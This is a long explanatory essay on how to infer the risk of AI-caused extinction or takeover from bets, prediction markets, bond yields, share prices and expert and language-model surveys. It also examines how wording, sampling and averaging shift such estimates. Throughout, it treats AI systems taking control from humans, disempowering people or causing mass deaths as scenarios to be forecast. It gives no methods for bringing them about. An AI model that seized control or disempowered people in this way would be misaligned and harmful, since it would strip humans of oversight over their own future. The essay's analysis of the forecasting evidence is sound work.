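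Yudkowsky's own explanation makes the bet even harder to interpret. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He proposed this bet partly as a joke, so that Caplan's winning streak would favor human survival, and stressed that it didn't necessarily express a strong belief.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us all by the end of 2027* describes a larger bet, made in 2024. A donor interested mainly in animal welfare gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay back €20,000 plus inflation. Compared with not borrowing, this breaks even for someone who puts the chance of doom by then at 50%, which was about Colbourn's view. The donor put the annual risk of extinction at one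 in ten million. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than a million, yet both were happy with the same price, so an outsider can't tell from the price which of them to believe.

Commenters objected that Colbourn had agreed to interest of about 21% a year above inflation and should have borrowed the money instead. He replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and that loans backed by his cryptocurrency cost around 10%, a rate that could rise. His main motive was to show that he meant what he said. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, but had trouble finding a way to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a contract against his house might not be enforceable, and having a third party hold the money would tie up funds he wanted to spend. The donor expected to receive about 90% of what he was owed.

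In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Colbourn had made the same bet with him as Yudkowsky. Caplan gives Colbourn $250, and Colbourn pays him $500 plus inflation in 2030 if the world hasn't ended. Nobody else had accepted the offer in nine years. Caplan also argued that pessimists who believed their own forecasts would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and said he had never met one who did.

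This is a reasonable challenge to somebody who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. It has much less force against a person who puts the chance at 30%, because they have a 70% chance of having to repay everything. If Yudkowsky had held that view in 2017, his expected repayment would have been $140 for every $100 he received, a cost of 2.6% a year after inflation. Many pessimists also want money to reduce the danger, and a reputation for wild borrowing may hinder them.

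A much smaller bet may be more informative. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000 plus inflation if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. This isn't equivalent to an ordinary loan, because Yudkowsky would owe nothing if the world survived without anyone creating such an AI. Ignoring interest, the deal makes financial sense for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of both events happening is below 1%. But he received only $10, so he may have made the bet for fun.

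The economist Robin Hanson has suggested another way to make a bet on disaster pay, which is to sell tickets to a shelter and see how much people will pay for them. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* objects that the buyer still profits only if the disaster happens. Tickets also make more sense for nuclear war than for AI, since a bunker is unlikely to protect people much from systems that control everything outside it.

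### Asking the experts later

Some markets resolve on a future opinion about the event. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences in 2100. The poll would ask what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The price was 38%, with 17 traders.

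Bettors on a high number can now collect, in principle, because the poll takes place only if humanity survives. But the experts polled will know that humanity survived, and one commenter predicted that their answers would show enormous hindsight bias. The same commenter added that if AGI does lead to doom, the poll will take place only in worlds where nobody built it. Another replied that people have judged the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without being badly misled by hindsight. Traders must also wait 74 years for their winnings, and one asked what happens if the market's creator is dead by then.

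A market can avoid the delay by using a poll that will appear sooner. Manifold (2024) has a market on whether the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in the next ESPAI survey will exceed 5%. At one point the price was 80%. In March 2026 the creator clarified that "next" meant the 2024 survey, whose results were still unpublished, and a commenter asked which of the survey's differently worded questions would count. Another commenter argued that the price was too high because respondents keep returning to 5% as a round number for "small but non-negligible". That may well be good trading advice, but it concerns how people fill in questionnaires rather than how likely the outcome is.

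Metaculus (2018) asks whether the site itself will predict that AI continues to pose a global catastrophic risk by 2040, so Metaculus's own future forecast will settle the question. The median forecast was 85% in December 2024. Like the XPT's reciprocal scoring, this rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which may all be wrong in the same way.

### Betting on smaller disasters

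Traders could also bet on harms that most of them would survive. In Manifold's market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, the prices add up to a 3% chance before 2030, 10% before 2035 and 78% before 2100, but only eight people had traded. The rules exclude deaths from human decisions in which AI was merely a tool, and incidents whose risks the operators knew about and ignored. Deaths caused by a system that a company released despite its own staff's warnings might therefore not count.

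The bigger difficulty is inferring the probability of losing control from these prices. One can extrapolate from a million deaths to billions by assuming that AI disasters, like wars and epidemics, become rarer by a fairly regular proportion as they get larger. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption. Commenting on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5% with seven traders, he wrote that in most cases where this happens AI kills everyone, so a bet on it pays only in the narrow range of cases where AI kills half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". If he is right, a low price for medium-sized disasters is compatible with a high risk of extinction, because traders have no reason to bet on outcomes that would kill them.

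Some bets depend on economic change rather than deaths. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044, as measured by tests such as a fourfold rise in real world output. Caplan judges whether a test has plausibly been met. The bet separates people who expect AI to be transformative from those who expect its effects to be like those of electricity or the internet, and that disagreement matters a great deal for the risk of takeover. But Karnofsky can win whether the change is wonderful or terrible, so we couldn't infer from a high price on his side that humans would still be in charge of the larger economy.

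## Do interest rates and share prices contain an estimate?

Long-term interest rates give some evidence of whether investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction soon. They don't contain a usable estimate of the chance that humans will lose control, because rates should move in the same direction whether investors expect growth or extinction, and might not move at all if they expect a takeover that spares people.

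Bonds avoid one weakness of the prediction markets on extinction, thin trading. Private investors hold many trillions of dollars of US government debt, and they can profit from a small price change within days. The most relevant figure is the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so the yields on these bonds show the real rate fairly directly.

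### Why hope and fear should both raise rates

In January 2023 the economics researchers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that real interest rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. People save in order to spend later, so they have less reason to save if they expect to be dead by then, or so rich that a little extra money hardly matters. Lenders then have less money to offer, and borrowers must pay higher interest.

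The argument rests on a standard formula called the Ramsey rule. Economists usually count the risk of death as part of impatience, but separating the two makes the role of extinction clearer:

r ≈ ρ + h + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), h is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. θ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

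Estimates of extinction usually cover decades, so they need converting into a yearly chance before they fit the formula. If P is the chance over n years and the risk is the same every year:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

| Chance of extinction | Period | Yearly chance, and percentage points added to the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (the XPT's median superforecaster) | 78 years | 0.005 |
| 20% | 74 years | 0.3 |
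| 10% (Hubinger's minimum) | 10 years | 1.0 |
| 35% | 10 years | 4.2 |

An extra 4 percentage points on the real interest rate would be hard to miss, but even a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 would add only about 0.3 points. That would be indistinguishable from the market's ordinary movements. The US ten-year real rate rose by about as much in the ten days to 16 November 2026, from 2.63% to 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

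The timing of the danger matters too, because a bond's yield reflects the average risk over the bond's life. If investors saw a 35% chance of extinction in the next ten years and none afterwards, ten-year rates would rise by about 4 percentage points, but thirty-year rates would rise by only about 1.4.

### How high rates have been

At the end of 2022, the ten-year and thirty-year real rates in the US were both 1.6%. Chow and colleagues compared these rates with their model's results for a well-known set of forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 2% and later rises to 4%. They assumed that transformative AI would bring a 15% chance of extinction and otherwise growth of 30% a year. On these assumptions, the model put the thirty-year real rate at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative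 AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 points. Real rates had never gone above 5% in their data, which covered the US, Britain, Australia and Canada from 1985 at the earliest.

They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a fortune.

Real rates have risen a lot since then. The ten-year rate was 2.92% in November 2026, 1.3 points above its level at the end of 2022, and the thirty-year rate had passed 3% by August, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界. AI caused part of the rise, but mainly for reasons that have little to do with extinction. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments, which compete for the same savings. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a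 fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and thought inflation and government deficits mattered more, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026).

Suppose, though, that new fear of extinction explained the entire 1.3 points. That would amount to a 12% chance of extinction over ten years:

1 − (1 − 0.013)^10 ≈ 0.12

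This makes it very unlikely that the typical investor has come to expect a 35% chance of extinction within a decade, though it isn't a strict upper limit, because other forces may have been pulling rates down at the same time. Investors could still share Hubinger's 10% estimate, since deficits and growth could easily offset or produce a change of one percentage point.

Even if interest rates were much higher, we couldn't infer from them how worried investors were. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the thirty-year rate they predicted rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors certain of utopia would behave almost the same way in the bond market as investors certain of doom, provided they expected AI at the same time. Low rates can still be evidence that investors expect neither outcome.

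### Growth, death and saving in the data

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used professional forecasts for 89 countries to test the link between expected growth and real interest rates. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates tended to rise by about half a point. The relationship was positive in every version of the test, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

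A reply on the same forum, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, had already questioned the simpler graphs in the original post. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect all public information.) Growth and interest rates were both higher a few decades ago, so what looks like many observations may be just two downward trends. Good investment opportunities could also raise both growth and interest rates, because companies borrow to pursue them and the economy then grows. Looking at changes over time, as the 2023 paper does, helps with the first problem but not the second.

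There is much less evidence on extinction, because economists can't measure how the true risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future, but they don't show whether a whole population would do the same because of a danger most people find abstract.

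### Bond yields when new models come out

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about it should move bond yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this by looking at US government bond yields around AI model releases. The first results covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models.

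Yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. (MIT Sloan's summary says that bond prices fell, but prices rise when yields fall.) To see whether this could be chance, the researchers drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured yields around them. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the result was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release (p = 0.04) but not within 30 (p = 0.13).

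They also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus users' forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13). The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17, with no significant change around the others. So yields fell when AI seemed to be progressing faster than expected, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts.

In a simple version of the theory, the average release corresponded to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering), or some mixture of the two. Taken literally, the second figure adds up to a fall of 2.9 points over the 30 releases. Investors' estimate of the yearly chance could only have fallen that far if it started at 2.9% or higher, and a 2.9% chance every year would make an extreme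 outcome about 89% likely by 2100. Such a belief is hard to reconcile with a total real interest rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions restrictive and consider alternatives.

One of their tests shows that a change in the chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Both are worthless if humanity dies out, so a change in the chance of extinction should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. But the ratio rose for bonds maturing in about nine years or more, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

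Other economists have explained how good news about AI could lower rates. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, because the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares, and workers who expect to lose out keep buying safe bonds. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

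If Maresca is right, the low rates of 2022 are weaker evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth than they seemed, because investors could have expected it and still accepted a low return. This objection depends on workers worrying about their future wages, so it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave no workers. In nearly all the models that Chow and colleagues reviewed, a higher chance of extinction raises the real interest rate. The exception is an economy in which nobody anticipates extinction.

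### Losing control without dying

If savers expect an AI takeover that people survive, interest rates might rise, fall or stay the same. Savers who expect AI systems to confiscate everything have as little reason to save as if they expected to die. Those who expect to be poor but still able to use their savings may save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues note that economists generally think survivable disasters lower real rates for this reason. If savers expect AI systems to slowly take control of a booming economy but leave everyone's savings intact, they would respond to the boom and have no financial reason to care about the loss of control.

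Shlegeris gives a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. If every takeover killed everyone immediately, that would add about 4 percentage points to real interest rates. But on Greenblatt's view, a 35% chance of takeover implies a 9% chance of extinction, which would add at most 0.9 points.

### Whose beliefs set the rate?

People who bet on doom can't collect if it comes, but a bond trader could profit earlier, when other people become frightened and rates rise. Chow and colleagues calculate that a 3-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund holding very long-term bonds by about 60%, a large gain for anyone betting against it. They mention that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds in this way. That bet would have made money from the rise in rates since 2022, though deficits and inflation seem to explain more of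 the rise than AI does.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* questions whether enough traders would do this. The post imagines a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns it on the last day has no use for the money, so nobody should buy it the day before, and the same reasoning rules out buying it any earlier. A trader who bets on higher rates therefore needs ordinary savers to notice the danger while there is still time to enjoy the profit. A few well-informed investors can't raise rates by spending more themselves. The post estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved, and it compares interest rates to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the US and Europe.

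That comparison probably goes too far, since large funds can move bond prices without waiting for households. But those funds probably haven't estimated the probability of extinction. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* observed that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Another forum commenter thought that traders had no probability in mind for transformative AI. Others found this hard to believe, given how much publicity the industry gets, and it must be less true now than in 2023. Still, a trader can forecast Nvidia's 2028 sales in detail without having an opinion on whether humans will be in charge in 2080.

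### Share prices

Shares seem a more natural place to look, because AI companies' profits depend directly on progress in AI. But a share's price combines the chance that AI succeeds with the chance that it kills the shareholders. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI succeeds under human control, $50 if AI disappoints and nothing if everyone dies. Ignoring interest and attitudes to risk, an investor would value it at $100 with either of these sets of beliefs:

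| | AI succeeds | AI disappoints | Everyone dies | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | $100 |
| Second investor | 45% | 20% | 35% | $100 |

The second investor is more hopeful about the technology and far more afraid of it, and the two effects cancel out.

Chow and colleagues give further reasons for caution about share prices. A government might seize a company that built transformative AI, or a privately held company might build it first, so publicly traded shares might not reflect the AI's full value. In the standard theory, faster growth also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Depending on how willing people are to shift their spending over time, good news about growth could lower share prices on average. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the 30 model releases.

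Companies' own spending is a better guide to what they expect to earn. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so this spending is good evidence that their managers expect AI to be enormously valuable. But a company could hand nearly all its decisions to AI systems and keep paying dividends, so even a correct forecast of its profits wouldn't show whether humans were still in control.

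## How much of the spread comes from wording, sampling and averaging?

Wording, sampling and averaging can each change a group's estimate of AI risk severalfold, and together they explain much of the difference between the published figures. They can't explain why researchers' answers to the same question in the same survey ranged from 0% to 100%.

The table below lists the main estimates in order of size. Two come from recent studies that borrowed a question from ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) polled the audience of a talk at Harvard University, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) posed the question to 241 language models.

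| People asked | Year | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in a debate project | 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.1% | – |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 44 Metaculus users | 2025 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 1% | 19.1% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | – |
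| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | – |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2100 | 5% | – |
| 655 AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2123 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | The same | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same | None | 10% | – |
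| 241 language models | 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% | 10.2% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | – |
| 814 Manifold traders | 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% (price) | – |
| 11 Samotsvety forecasters | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over | 2100 | 25% (geometric mean of odds) | – |
| Worried participants in the debate project | 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 25% | – |
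| 59 summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk | 2026 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | None | About 50% | 50.5% |

In the debate project, Rosenberg and colleagues brought sceptics and worried specialists together. The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, but some of that gap comes from the choice of event. In the XPT, the same AI experts gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

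### Wording

Researchers also use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. In *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, the average estimate for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk was more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current trends continue. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about the death of more than 10% of the world's population, their median estimate for 2030 was 0.3%. One person could hold both views, because 10% of the world's population is at least 800 times the million deaths that could count as a catastrophe in the first study.

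The XPT organisers found the largest wording effect in a sample of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. The organisers then showed the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

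0.05 ÷ (1 / 15,000,000) = 750,000

The new format changed the answer by a factor of 750,000, whereas the top and bottom estimates in the table differ by a factor of 500.

The smaller number isn't reliable evidence of what people really believed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up to Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The organisers removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that was left. Karger wasn't sure whether they had a poor sense of small probabilities or only wanted to convey that the risk was very low. Either way, they seem to have started with "very unlikely" and picked a number from the scale they were given.

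Public figures do this too. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. When a journalist pressed her for a number, she said about 15%.

Examples can improve an estimate as well as distort it. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. This is weak evidence that examples would help with extinction, because it comes from one person answering one question, and stings, unlike extinction, have official statistics.

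When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the experiment on the XPT's experts or superforecasters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both. Most of the experts already had views on the subject, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. Suppose the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold:

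0.38% ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1 in 260,000

3% ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1 in 330,000

Both groups would then think extinction through AI about as likely as death by lightning, and the famous gap between them would be gone.

Some evidence suggests that AI researchers are sensitive to wording, though none of it shows an effect this large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the ESPAI survey asked half of its respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked the other half for the chance by a given year. The first half's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second half's put it 34 years away. ESPAI's median estimate for extinction or disempowerment also doubled when the question mentioned inability to control AI. These were fairly gentle changes in wording, and it's an open question how much a list of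 rare events would change the same people's answers.

The experiment on the public also changed both the format and the examples at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. One commenter suspected the format, because people mostly meet "1 in X" in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group ordinary examples, such as rolling a five with a die, in the "1 in X" format. This test would be cheap, and it seems worth running with experts before anyone relies on the difference between 0.4% and 3%.

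Experts can also be influenced by other experts' estimates. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who had given 22% suspected that others didn't want to go above 10% because they saw it as the "doomer" opinion.

### Sampling

On similar questions, the median answer was 5% among AI researchers, 25% among summit attendees and about 50% among the Harvard audience. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, co-wrote both the book and the study. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after the event.

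Kestin and Soares changed ESPAI's question in two ways that could have raised the answers. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Such an assumption can matter a lot, since LEAP's experts gave 2% or 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 depending on the assumed speed of AI progress. Kestin and Soares also had people choose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Only one range was below 5%, and it was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", while five were above 20%. Someone who would have typed 3% might hesitate to choose a range whose label includes "impossible".

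Pollsters had already asked another of the study's questions in exactly the same words, so wording can't explain the differences in the answers. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 and 70% of American voters polled in 2023. AI progress between 2024 and 2026 may account for some of the 53-point gap between the undergraduates and the audience, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend the talk.

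Familiarity with the arguments for AI risk didn't explain the audience's high estimates either, since people who knew little about them arrived with much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. Their estimates diverged during the event, which consisted of a short talk, a longer conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Of the 15 people with little prior knowledge, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The median for the whole audience rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous.

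Sampling effects also show up within ESPAI, where everyone received the same invitation. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 10% among researchers with a first degree from Asia and 5% among those with one from North America or Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more.

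In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which may have raised the experts' median estimate. In the most extreme case, if every attendee among the experts gave a higher estimate than every non-attendee, removing the attendees would lower the median to what had been the 29th percentile, the midpoint of the remaining 58%. The real effect must be smaller, since some attendees surely gave low estimates. The 42% also covers experts on nuclear war and biology, so the share among AI experts alone may differ.

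Refusals to take part could also have shifted the medians. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to participate because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. Those who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger thought the most worried experts might also have refused, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers. If both happened, the XPT understated the gap between the two groups.

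Small samples also make medians vary by chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 95% confidence intervals for the XPT's medians on extinction through AI. Each interval shows how much the median varied when a computer repeatedly drew new samples from the actual answers.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
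| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' interval is so wide that a different few dozen experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8% instead of 3%. It overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' interval, but chance could explain the whole gap only if it had pushed the superforecasters' median down and the experts' median up. Even the experts on nuclear war and biology gave about five times the superforecasters' figure, so the gap isn't limited to people who work on AI. The intervals account for chance in who was sampled, but not for any bias in who signed up.

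Groups drawn from the same large survey can give very different results. On ESPAI's general question, 5% of the 1,321 answers were 70% or more, and at least 5% were zero. That makes about 66 people at each end, more than the 59 whose answers the summit organisers published. Someone could therefore pick two groups of AI researchers from this sample, each larger than the summit survey, with a median of 0% in one and at least 70% in the other.

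### Averaging

The same 1,321 answers had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean.

Forecasters often use a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used for its 25%. To compare the three, take five people who disagree about as widely as real respondents do:

| Person | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.001% | 0.00001 |
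| Ben | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Chloe | 5% | 0.053 |
| David | 10% | 0.111 |
| Emma | 80% | 4 |

The median is Chloe's 5%. The mean is 19%, and over four fifths of it comes from Emma's estimate. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives pooled odds of about 0.012, or a probability of 1.2%. Researchers could correctly report these five people's views as 1%, 5% or 19%, depending on which average they used.

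The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the five has the correct probability and we have no idea which. Each person is then equally likely to be right, so the overall chance is the average of their answers, 19%. The mean also keeps related estimates consistent, since the mean for extinction and the mean for survival without power add up to the mean for both together. But it gives a lot of weight to anyone who carelessly answers with a high number. Even if the other four answered 0%, Emma's answer alone would keep the mean at 16%.

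The median doesn't depend on how far the highest and lowest answers are from the middle. That makes it a good summary if extreme answers are mostly mistakes or protests, but a bad one if the most worried people know something others don't.

The geometric mean of odds treats disagreements as ratios. Moving one estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 changes the result as much as moving it from 1% to about 50%. This makes sense if people form their estimates by combining pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds. If all five learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too. The method also assumes that people know the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, which the survey of college graduates gives reason to doubt. If Anna changed her answer from the first to the second, the mean and median would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall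 from 1.2% to 0.5%.

A single answer of zero makes the pooled odds zero, whatever the other answers are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT's results, leaves zeros out of all its averages, but this excludes the most confident sceptics, whose answers should count. The alternative is to replace each zero with a small number, but the researcher has to make that number up. If 5% of a group answered zero, using one in a million instead of one in a thousand would lower the pooled odds by about 30%. Anyone applying this method to ESPAI's data would face the same choice.

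The choice of average also affects comparisons between groups. The summit attendees' median estimate was five times that of the AI researchers, and the Harvard audience's was ten times, but the ratios between the means are only about two and three. The medians differ so much partly because the AI researchers' median doesn't reflect the large minority of them who agree with the summit attendees.

### Why 241 language models agree

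Kauk gave ESPAI's general question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026, and collected five answers from each model at every reasoning level it offered. At default settings, the models' median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70% and varied five times as much. Loss of control over AI was listed as the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers.

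The models' close agreement is weaker evidence for a figure near 10% than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from much the same human writing, probably including the ESPAI results. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also adjust how their models answer sensitive questions, and may do so in similar ways. Ten per cent lies between the median and the mean of the human answers, about where a summary of the published debate would fall.

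A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would be worth as much as n answers whose errors are correlated:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two answers' errors, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for copies. If ρ were 0.5, the 241 models' answers would be equivalent to 241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2 independent answers. Asking another thousand models wouldn't raise that number above 2. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and the true value could well be higher.

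Simple copying doesn't fully explain some of Kauk's results. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This may be because they are better at assessing the danger, or because they absorbed more of what worried people write. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together. That could reflect growing knowledge, or developers' training data and methods becoming more alike.

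The human estimates aren't fully independent either. A hundred people who all rely on Toby Ord's 10% don't add much to Ord.

### The gaps that remain

Some of the largest gaps in the table shrink a lot when the estimates are adjusted to cover the same event. The summit attendees' 25% is 66 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, but the summit question also included disempowerment and causes other than AI. If the superforecasters shared Greenblatt's guess that one AI takeover in four ends in extinction, their 0.38% would imply about a 1.5% chance of takeover. Their median for extinction from all causes was 1%, so other causes would add roughly 0.6%, for a total of about 2.1%. The summit figure would still be 12 times as high. If they thought only one takeover in 20 would end in extinction, the total would be about 8%, and the summit figure would be three times as high. Nobody asked them what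 share of takeovers would end in extinction, so the difference in definitions could explain most of this gap or rather little of it.

The fivefold gap between the summit attendees and AI researchers comes mostly from who answered. The two surveys asked similar questions, and ESPAI's own changes of wording moved the median by a factor of two at most. The dates may matter too, since ESPAI's survey is from 2023 and the summit's is from 2026, but we can't say how much without newer ESPAI results.

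Averaging can't explain the eightfold gap between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters, because both figures are medians. The two groups answered the same question in the same months, so wording can't explain the gap either, unless they react differently to percentages. The experts' ties to effective altruism may account for part of the gap.

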